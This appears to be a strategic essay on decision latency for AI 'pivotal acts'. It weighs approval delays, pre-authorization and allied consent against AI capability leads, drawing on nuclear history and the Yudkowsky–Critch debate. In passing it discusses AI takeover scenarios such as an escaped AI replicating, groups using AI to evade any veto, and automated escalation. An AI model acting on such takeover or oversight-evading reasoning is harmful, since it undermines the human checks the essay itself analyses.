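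Suppose a president has followed the project for months and has agreed in advance which test would count as proof. Truman needed about five days in a similar position, so recognition (R) might take one to seven days. Suppose also that the approvals take 45 days, as they might have in 1945, and that officials began them 41 to 45 days before readiness. Up to four days of approvals would then remain at readiness. The order would come one to 11 days after readiness, and recognition would be the longest stage.

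Now suppose nobody prepared and the plan goes through ordinary interagency and legal review. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that R could be from three days to four weeks. Authorization might take between 45 days, the estimate for 1945, and 130 days, the time Truman's government spent arguing about the hydrogen bomb. Decision latency would then be 48 to 158 days. Lawyers would account for about three of those days if they worked as fast as they have recently, and arguments between officials would take most of the rest. The two American attacks on Iran were much quicker, but both relied on existing forces and plans.

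If an ally also has to consent, its answer might take 65 days, as Britain's did in 1945, or up to 123 days, as NATO's did in 1998. If American officials asked on the day they began their own review, both would take 65 to 130 days in total. If they settled their own position first, both would take 110 to 253 days. Asking early would therefore save 45 to 123 days, but officials would be telling the ally about a plan that the president may never adopt.

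| Illustration | Recognition | Approvals left at readiness | Decision latency | Execution | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared executive act | 1–7 days | 0–4 days | 1–11 days | 0–2 days | Recognition |
| Unprepared, ordinary review | 3–28 days | 45–130 days | 48–158 days | 0–2 days | Authorization |
| Unprepared, with allied consent | 3–28 days | 65–253 days | 68–281 days | 0–2 days | Authorization |

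Even the slowest prepared order comes 37 days sooner than the fastest unprepared one. A prepared president uses up between 2 and 22 percent of a seven-week lead, while an unprepared one uses up nearly all of it even in the fastest case. The ranges are probably too wide in one respect, because the stages are unlikely to be all fast or all slow. They also exclude plans that leaders would drop.

### What a delay costs

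AI models keep improving while officials deliberate. Progress is often measured by the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that this length has been doubling roughly every four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, though two newer models had beaten that trend. For software tasks, the institute calculated 4 to 4.2 months from METR's data.

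If the length doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) in d days. The table also gives results for two longer doubling times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, and AISI's own estimate in November 2025 was eight months.

| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 8 months |
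|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 180 days | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

These factors measure how far the best models advance, not how much of its lead a company loses, since the company can keep developing its own system while its directors deliberate. But a delay can make the original test out of date. After 90 days, a rival's defenders might have tools that handle tasks 1.7 times as long, and an attack that worked against a copy of the rival's old network might fail against the new one.

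The measure is disputed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such tests favor tidy tasks with clear answers. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. An attack on a defended network is also a messy, real task, so the left-hand column may overstate the effect of a delay.

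How much a delay matters also depends on how long the lead will last. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even if AI progressed gradually, there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thought the project would need a lead of 0.3 to 3 years, and could keep it by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's. The low end of that range is about 110 days, and an unprepared government could use up between 44 and 100 percent of a lead that short.

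In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument about keeping the lead because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 100 private ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the project is a year ahead. If public discoveries raise the rival's pace to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the project only about five weeks ahead. A reader replied that this changed the timing but not the main claim. Kokotajlo answered that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because leads shrink automatically when most progress is shared.

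After the correction, he still stood by the range of 0.3 to 3 years and his view that leads of that length are reasonably common. But the range rests on an analogy with industrial history that he admitted he had not investigated in detail.

The correction means that slow approvals use up more of the lead, because officials won't necessarily work faster when the technology advances faster. If faster shared progress cut a six-month lead to three months, the quickest unprepared order would use up 53 percent of the lead instead of 26 percent. Progress at one company may already have sped up this much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed from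 the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. A speedup would lengthen a company's lead if it stayed within that company, but could shorten the lead if it spread to rivals.

### Contingency plans and early legal opinions

A contingency plan settles targets, people and equipment in advance. Departments can argue over a draft before readiness, which increases p, and teams can rehearse, which shortens execution. But each person who works on the plan could reveal it. Officials also tend to offer the plan they already have, even when their leaders want something smaller, as the Air Force did over Cuba in 1962.

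Preparations can also alarm a rival. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for a Singaporean research school, warns that a deployment meant to preserve flexibility can look like preparation for escalation. Leaders may then have to respond to reactions that their own precautions caused. Phua suggests asking of each step whether others can see it, whether leaders can reverse it, and whether it creates commitments or narrows later options. Writing a plan on an isolated computer should be safe on all these counts, but moving much of a company's computing power into reserve for an attack would not be, because employees and suppliers would notice.

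Lawyers can also start early, as they did before the Maduro raid by building on months of earlier advice. This saves only about three days if the plan is already finished, but it can save more if a legal doubt would otherwise hold up every other department. However, lawyers who start early have to assume what the capability will do. If they approve a system that disables software for a day and the finished system destroys hardware, a president in a hurry might rely on the old opinion anyway. Signing a covert-action finding early would also reduce secrecy, because the president would then ordinarily have to tell Congress's intelligence committees.

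### Eisenhower's advance authority

Pre-authorization leaves no approvals to wait for, so decision latency falls to R. In the best-documented example, President Dwight Eisenhower authorized senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without asking him. He wanted them to be able to respond if a Soviet attack left no time for consultation or cut them off from him.

Preparing this authority was slow. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, by the National Security Council's executive secretary, describes the early steps. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons against air attacks. On 22 May 1957 he approved a broader authorization that also covered attacks by sea and on American forces abroad. It could not take effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions and the State Department and Eisenhower had accepted them. Fifteen months after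 he approved it, the two departments were still submitting drafts. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower approved the instructions in late 1959, about two and a half years after the broader authorization. Officials could accept this delay because the emergency they were planning for had not begun.

Allies were one reason for the delay. The State and Defense Departments disagreed about whether commanders defending troops abroad would have to respect agreements with the host countries, and Eisenhower decided that they would. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, also feared that the instructions would leak and that allies would restrict American weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower answered that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification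 of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*).

The public learned of the instructions only in the early 1980s. The government did not release their text until 2001, with parts still removed, so for decades outsiders could not judge them. Lyndon Johnson approved similar instructions in March 1964, but during that year's election campaign he denied that commanders had any such authority.

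Eisenhower tried to limit the control he gave up. A commander facing a Soviet attack had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as the survival of his command allowed, and his authority ended once he could reach the president. Eisenhower did not want commanders to pass the authority down without his specific approval. An early draft, described in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* from The President and the Bomb, limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use immediately. Eisenhower also had officials tighten the wording so that nobody could assume the authority through "accident or misinformation".

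The wording could still lead to serious mistakes. Lay noticed that a single submarine trying to enter a major American port could count as an attack. Commanders could also assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, but Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. Burr adds that the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet-led troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war.

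The arrangement may also have weakened control. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command as a consultant to the Pentagon, later reported that the admiral in charge of the Pacific had passed his authority to lower commanders because communications often failed. Kennedy and Johnson could have withdrawn the arrangement but kept it in much the same form. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites sources who said parts of it still existed in 1998.

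Conditions for a decisive AI act would be even harder to write. Eisenhower's instructions mainly described attacks in progress, but an AI company or government would have to define when its own system worked well enough and when a rival had come dangerously close, which are both matters of judgment. Pre-authorization would therefore replace some of the work of getting approval with the work of deciding whether the conditions had been met. Suppose it cuts outstanding approvals from 45 days to none, but the leaders demand four weeks of confirming tests instead of three days. Decision latency would then fall from 48 days to 28.

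OpenAI could pre-authorize pauses in 2026 more easily than a government could pre-authorize destroying a rival's data centers, because OpenAI can restart work after a false alarm. A government can't reverse the destruction, so it has more reason to insist on a fresh decision before acting.

### Can AI speed up the decision?

AI systems could test a capability, draft legal opinions and answer officials' technical questions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines how much time such help could save in cyber operations. Individual steps like scanning a network are already fast, but whole operations are slower because people and bureaucracies have to settle what they want and which risks they accept. Lohn expects some of these delays to shrink if people delegate decisions to machines, but argues that even superhuman machines might not eliminate them, because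 somebody would still have to find out and take into account the different and often unstated preferences of the people affected.

In the unprepared illustration, suppose AI halves recognition time and saves two days of legal work, but officials argue for as long as before. Decision latency would fall from 48–158 days to about 45–142. If AI also halved the time spent arguing, latency would be roughly 23–78 days. The benefit depends mainly on whether AI can help people agree, which Lohn doubts.

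Officials can also change their procedures. Lohn mentions delegating tactical decisions and writing purchase approvals that automatically cover new releases of an approved product. Automatic approval works well for routine software, but it could be dangerous for a decisive AI capability, because a new release might give the system dangerous abilities that nobody had reviewed.

White (2026), the deputy director of a center at the US Army War College, describes a more complete form of delegation. Air defense systems such as Iron Dome predict where a threat will be and fire automatically, so the commander must set the conditions for firing in advance. This is pre-authorization in which the machine also recognizes when the conditions are met, and it can cut decision latency to almost zero. White warns that an enemy could feed such a system false signals to provoke an attack. Two automated systems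 could also escalate against each other before any leader noticed, much as trading algorithms did in the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. He recommends requiring near-certainty before acting in ambiguous crises and defaulting to restraint when in doubt.

Phua worries that machines will speed up only the warning. An AI system can flag unusual activity in seconds, but leaders still have to work out what a rival intends and consult their allies. They may feel pressure to respond before they understand the warning, because waiting seems riskier than taking a precaution. If they do, recorded recognition time will fall even though they haven't correctly recognized what is happening. In 1983, Soviet warning systems falsely indicated a possible missile attack, and there was time to reassess the alarm because no counterattack followed automatically.

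Lohn and Phua can both be right, because AI may produce test results and warnings much faster without helping people interpret them that much faster. METR's results from November 2026 support this distinction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the weaker results. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

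That weakness may not last. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in research sessions where a person had taken a detour, and asked models to suggest the next step. Its best model's suggestion was better than the person's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The comparison favored the models because Anthropic chose moments when people had done poorly, but the improvement suggests that AI advice on difficult choices is getting better. Leaders would still have to decide whether to trust that advice, especially if it came from the system they were considering using.

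Governments may delegate decisions to AI before they have good reason to. Lohn suggests that fear of an adversary's AI could speed up the use of AI in strategic decisions more than any actual improvement in the technology would. A government might hand a decision to AI because it believes its rival already has, even if neither knows how well AI would decide.

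## Is institutional slowness an objection to pivotal acts, or a safeguard?

Most ways of speeding up the decision leave fewer people able to stop the act. People who think that only a pivotal act can prevent catastrophe will welcome this, while those who think the act itself might be the catastrophe will see slow institutions as protection.

### The objection from delay

The argument against relying on a pivotal act has three premises and a conclusion:

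1. The act works only if its holder's lead is longer than decision latency and execution time together.
2. Institutions add weeks or months to decision latency.
3. Leads are short, and their holders don't know how long they will last.
4. Therefore a plan that relies on a pivotal act will often fail, even if the AI system works.

The premise about institutions fits the earlier illustration in which an unprepared American government took 48 to 158 days to give the order. Uncertainty makes the problem worse than a comparison of averages suggests. Suppose a lead is equally likely to last 30, 50 or 180 days, and the decision and act together are equally likely to take 20, 60 or 120. The holder has 20 days to spare on average, but if the two durations are independent, the act comes too late in four of the nine equally likely combinations.

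The premise about leads is easier to dispute. A model usually holds first place on a capability index for about seven weeks, but the rival that overtakes it may still be unable to defeat or repeat a decisive act. The relevant lead could therefore last much longer, and the best-known advocate of pivotal acts thinks it would.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, believes that an AI system far more capable than people would by default kill everyone, so its makers would have to get it right on the first try. He doesn't think developers can avoid the danger by agreeing not to build such a system, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the most powerful developers held back, weaker ones would still get there later, and a developer who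 built only a weak, harmless system wouldn't stop the others. He concludes that whoever is first must use its system for one very large task that stops everyone else.

Yudkowsky gives burning all GPUs as an example of a pivotal act but doesn't advocate it, and he considers it a mild overestimate of the power such an act would need. He expects every known pivotal act to stay outside the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable policies.

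Yudkowsky would also accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks everyone will die otherwise. A cabinet that shared his premises might agree, but one that didn't would refuse within minutes, and preparation would not make it approve any sooner. He has acknowledged this difficulty, and doesn't expect the owners or home governments of the leading companies to agree knowingly to a pivotal act. He finds it easier to imagine a company's head forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with a small state such as Singapore.

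*AGI Ruin* mostly describes rivals catching up within six months to three years. If that is right, even the slowest order in the unprepared illustration would come in time, although waiting for an ally's consent could make it too late. Yudkowsky has also said rivals might catch up in as little as three months, which is shorter than many of the unprepared estimates. By his estimates, delay is a serious problem only if rivals catch up toward the low end of the range, but refusal is a problem however long they take.

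### Seeking approval early

A supporter of pivotal acts could try to get approval before the capability is ready. In the earlier illustration, this cut decision latency to between 1 and 11 days. A reader of an essay by Critch, the AI researcher who proposed pivotal processes, compared this to the COVID-19 pandemic. The reader said that someone who already knew the officials at the Food and Drug Administration, and had vaccine factories and trial designs ready, could have won approval much faster. In the reader's view, a group with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa.

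Critch (2022) argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that preparing for a pivotal act does harm. He imagines an institution that intends for years to shut down all other AI projects by force, by destroying their data or hardware, running propaganda campaigns against them or threatening them. It would have to hire people who could tolerate such hostility to the outside world, and other organizations would stop cooperating with it. As it grew, its members would begin to suspect newcomers of disloyalty. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them. Employees who left would tell other companies about the plan, and staff there would fear for their property and even their safety. Those companies would then race harder and take more risks.

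If Critch is right, preparing early shortens the holder's lead as well as the approval process. Suppose preparation saves 60 days of approvals, but frightened rivals work faster and cut the lead from 180 days to 110. The holder then has ten fewer days to act than if it had not prepared.

Critch offers no measurements, and he wrote that the successful laboratories did not have such intentions in 2022, so there is little experience to test his prediction against. The prediction is more convincing for companies, whose employees often move to competitors, than for a contingency plan known to a few military officers. But a government that hired a company to supply the system would also be exposed to leaks from the company.

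### Acting through a small group

A few people who trust one another can decide in days, but they need others who are willing to carry out the decision. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch points out that a chief executive has reason to worry about employees who would break into other companies for the greater good. One of them might leave with a copy of the system on a thumb drive and use it against the chief executive. People selected for their willingness to ignore rules may also ignore the limits of the plan.

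Even if the group succeeded, its own government could arrest the members and seize the system within hours. If a small state protected them, larger states whose property they had destroyed would put that state under great pressure. The group could avoid this only if its system could also defeat governments, but then nobody could correct the group afterwards.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a similar danger in a state project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A system that gave the United States a decisive military advantage abroad would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home. If they evaded a veto to carry out one necessary act, they could also evade any later veto. A race makes this danger worse because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, without public input.

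Yudkowsky could answer that a risk of tyranny is better than near-certain extinction. This would be a good reason to bypass institutions if the group carrying out the act were right about the danger, its own system and the act's effects. But a group that bypasses everyone else loses the people most likely to notice if it is wrong about any of these.

### Choosing an act that needs few approvals

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that no mild act would be enough. "There are no pivotal weak acts," he writes. He reasons that if people could stop dangerous AI without a dangerous AI system of their own, they could do it now. For example, he imagines having GPT-4 improve public debate by posting well-informed arguments on Twitter. He thinks this would be "cool" but would not stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

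His argument is about how powerful the AI has to be, not how many people have to approve its use. A secret military cyberattack on a foreign rival could be devastating, yet American law requires few approvals for it and few outsiders would examine it. A company has no lawful way to do anything equivalent.

The easiest lawful act for a company is to show others what it has found. Critch thinks Yudkowsky's argument overlooks this option. He agrees that a safe first project would not end the danger if the world let others continue, but he doesn't think it follows that the first developer must stop them by itself. He expects companies to develop surprising capabilities before they reach human-level AI. They could demonstrate these to neutral, influential people who had not believed in them, and those people could help regulate the technology.

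In the discussion under Critch's essay, one reader identified the main disagreement as whether anyone could persuade the United Nations or similar bodies to act. The reader argued that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that supporters of pivotal acts know others could help but doubt that anyone could persuade them to.

Events in 2026 give each side some support. American officials took the dangers of Claude Mythos Preview seriously within days, and the White House later forced Anthropic to withdraw a product, so a demonstration can persuade powerful outsiders quickly. But the safety accord companies signed that autumn was voluntary, and OpenAI resumed training its most capable models after an 11-day pause.

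Another reader asked why a safe leading project would have to shut anyone down. It could supply vaccines and other defenses, deter attackers, help rivals compromise and gain influence peacefully. Hardly any of this would need emergency approval. The weakness, raised later in the discussion, is that careful projects spend time and money on safety, so careless ones might overtake them.

### Many institutions instead of one

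Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AI system escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. But he objects to AI companies planning to build these weapons themselves. He prefers a pivotal process because the world would change piece by piece and nobody would need to fear a single laboratory, though he does not predict that this process will succeed.

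In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run Critch's network of electromagnetic pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the example "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening pivotal acts are. Elsewhere he challenged Critch to first get governments to ban gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous), because he thought that should be vastly simpler.

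Other readers objected that software able to recognize rogue AI would have to be so complicated that a capable AI could probably hack it. They also said that an emitter able to reach a distant data center might amount to a missile, and that a false alarm could send it into another country. The network would take years to build, but because its use would be authorized in advance, it could then act in seconds.

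Yudkowsky himself later called on states to act together. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he proposed that they shut down all large computing clusters and training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and set a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. He wanted states to fear a violation of the ban more than an armed conflict between nations. This proposal is much closer to a pivotal process than to action by a secret team, although it relies more openly on force than Critch's does.

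States can begin negotiating a worldwide ban before anyone has a decisive capability, and time spent negotiating then doesn't use up anyone's lead. Delay is therefore not necessarily a stronger objection to a ban than to a pivotal act, even though a ban needs far more approvals. The danger is that someone will get the capability before the negotiations end.

### Would the act buy much time?

Past sabotage gives some reason to doubt the argument's assumption that an act ends the danger if it comes in time. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to attack Iran's uranium enrichment, destroyed perhaps a tenth of Iran's centrifuges. AI developers can keep backups on offline computers. If an attack destroyed only GPUs, they could try to train on other processors, and chip designers could look for designs that the attacker's system would not recognize.

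An attacker would then have to strike again, and each attack might need separate approval. If each attack set rivals back by 200 days and each approval took 100, leaders would spend half the time they gained deciding whether to approve the next attack. A standing authorization would avoid these delays, but it would give the attacker permanent permission to destroy other people's computers.

Cederborg (2024) argues that even a complete shutdown of rivals might not buy much time, because the group that stopped them might have its own pressing reasons to launch a more powerful system soon. He calls this internal time pressure. In one of his scenarios, the UN Security Council authorizes an AI that reliably stops all unauthorized projects, but people then have very little time to choose the goals of the AI that will shape the long-term future. One of the candidates has a flaw that nobody has noticed,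 and if it wins, humanity dies out gently over a few dozen generations. Cederborg therefore proposes studying which goals would be safe now, instead of counting on having time later. He assumes the internal pressure rather than showing that it is likely, but his scenario shows that stopping rivals doesn't remove every reason to hurry.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, reserves the term for good events that secure a win or make one drastically more likely. By that definition, an act that brought only a short pause could still count if people used the pause well, though some would say that an act that gains little time was never pivotal. The definition also means that officials asked to approve an act could not be sure it would be pivotal.

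### How slowness could reassure rivals

On the safeguard view, the same delays are valuable. Time gave President Kennedy the chance to change his mind during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it could allow someone to find a fatal mistake in an AI plan. Slow institutions might also make rivals less likely to start a preventive war. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers such a war especially plausible if a country cannot credibly promise not to use advanced AI to dominate its adversaries. A president who can order an attack alone and on the same day will find it hard to make that promise credibly.

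Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do so. They define "restraint" as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even after gaining the power to do so easily. In their simple model, a leading state is either restrained or aggressive. Its rival doesn't know which, and must decide whether to start a war before the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. Let V be what an aggressive leader would gain by exploiting that advantage, and m what it would lose by breaking a promise not to. Breaking the promise brings V − m and keeping it brings 0, so an aggressive leader keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. If V is 100 and the leader would lose only 5 in reputation, it will break the promise.

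The result is different if the leader loses m whatever it does later. It then compares V − m with −m, so m cancels out and exploitation is still better by V. An aggressive leader would accept losing m to look restrained, avoid a war and attack later. By the same reasoning, a compulsory waiting period would not reassure a rival much, because a government set on domination could wait 30 days and then attack. A legislature with the power to forbid the attack would be more reassuring.

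Patell and Guest propose that the US government adopt public procedures for changing the written specifications that state how its AI models should behave. They also propose that auditors check what happens after anyone removes a limit on a model's use, and that as few people as possible have access to the unrestricted version. These rules would make an attack harder to carry out and make breaking a public commitment more politically damaging.

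Patell and Guest also want more oversight of Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive secrets. The defense secretary can "waive" normal reporting on such a program, so that only a few leaders and staff of the congressional defense and intelligence committees learn of it. They suggest barring these waivers for weapons derived from AI. The Pentagon could also state that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression.

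Their proposals on war powers would require a president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, and would replace the vague deadline for reporting some covert actions with a fixed one. Stronger versions would give Congress more authority over the decision itself. They warn that the wording matters. A 2014 bill on consultation covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

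Patell and Guest admit that each of these measures would probably be inadequate alone. A penalty that looks heavy today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Leaders leave office, and those who remain may become more aggressive once domination is possible. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to impose a punishment. New rules for AI weapons could also alert rivals that such weapons were coming.

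They reply that the United States would not have to remove all doubt. A rival may be unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the Americans will get one, or that they would abuse it. Modest reassurance could then be enough to make war unattractive, and it would have to last only until the balance of power changed.

For harder cases, Patell and Guest discuss more speculative arrangements. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. This would let outsiders impose a real penalty, but a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to this today.

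### What slowness costs

Procedures that delay an attack can also delay defense. If an escaped AI system doubled its number of copies every two days, ten days of approvals would leave defenders with 32 times as many copies to find. OpenAI partly solves this problem by making its own models easier to stop than to release, and a government could do the same for AI systems it controls.

The distinction breaks down when the dangerous system runs on someone else's computers. Shutting it down would protect the public, but it would also be an attack on the owner, who might be in a nuclear-armed country. Critch's emergency weapons are meant for this situation. Officials would have to decide quickly whether the emergency was real, and a leader who wanted to cripple a competitor would have a strong incentive to claim that it was.

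Visible delay could also provoke a war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to superintelligence risks an attack unless its adversaries don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project or think they can win the race themselves. An adversary might bomb or hack data centers and chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited. In their account, the attack has to come before the system is finished. But a finished system can't protect its owner until someone has permission to use it, so a slow decision gives the adversary more time to attack. A public debate in Congress would reveal that the capability existed and that the president was not yet free to use it.

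An adversary that expects Congress to approve whatever the president wants will see the debate as a reason to strike immediately, but if it thinks members may well refuse, waiting looks safer. A government could reduce the danger by publishing the rules in advance and deliberating in secret, though rivals would then have to trust that the participants were really free to object.

### Delay and the power to refuse

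Advisers who have time to scrutinize a decision may not do so. In February 2026, Trump's advisers had 16 days to consider war with Iran, and most still left the choice to him.

A simple calculation shows why deference matters more than days. Suppose five officials judge a proposed attack, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the attack goes ahead depends on how many of them must agree:

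| Rule | If the attack is unwise | If the attack is wise |
|---|---|---|
| Any one official can order it | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority rule prevents nearly all the unwise attacks and permits nearly all the wise ones. But if the other four officials follow the president, every rule gives the same result as the president deciding alone, with 10 percent of unwise attacks and 90 percent of wise ones going ahead. Another month changes nothing unless they use it to form their own opinions. Real officials also share advisers and sources, so their mistakes would be less independent than in the table.

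The arguments for and against slowness therefore depend on what happens during the delay. A delay can protect people from a mistake or an abuse of power, and can give rivals a reason to believe a promise, if someone outside the leader's circle learns what the act would do, can forbid it, and can expect others to obey. A delay that only postpones the order, as when aircraft wait for clear weather or a lawyer takes a week to approve what the client has already decided, uses up the lead and usually offers neither benefit.

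A veto need not cause much delay. Henry Stimson's veto saved Kyoto in 1945 without delaying the bombing of other cities. A law could give a few congressional leaders 24 hours to examine a proposed AI attack and block it, which would use about 2 percent of a seven-week lead. For the veto to work, the leaders would need their own technical staff and access to the test results beforehand, and the people running the system would have to refuse to carry out an attack the leaders had blocked.

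If the lead is short, however, postponement can have the same effect as refusal. An official who leaves a proposal undecided for 50 days has blocked any act that depended on a seven-week lead. This might prevent a disaster, but it would stop a wise act as surely as a reckless one, without the official having to judge which it was.
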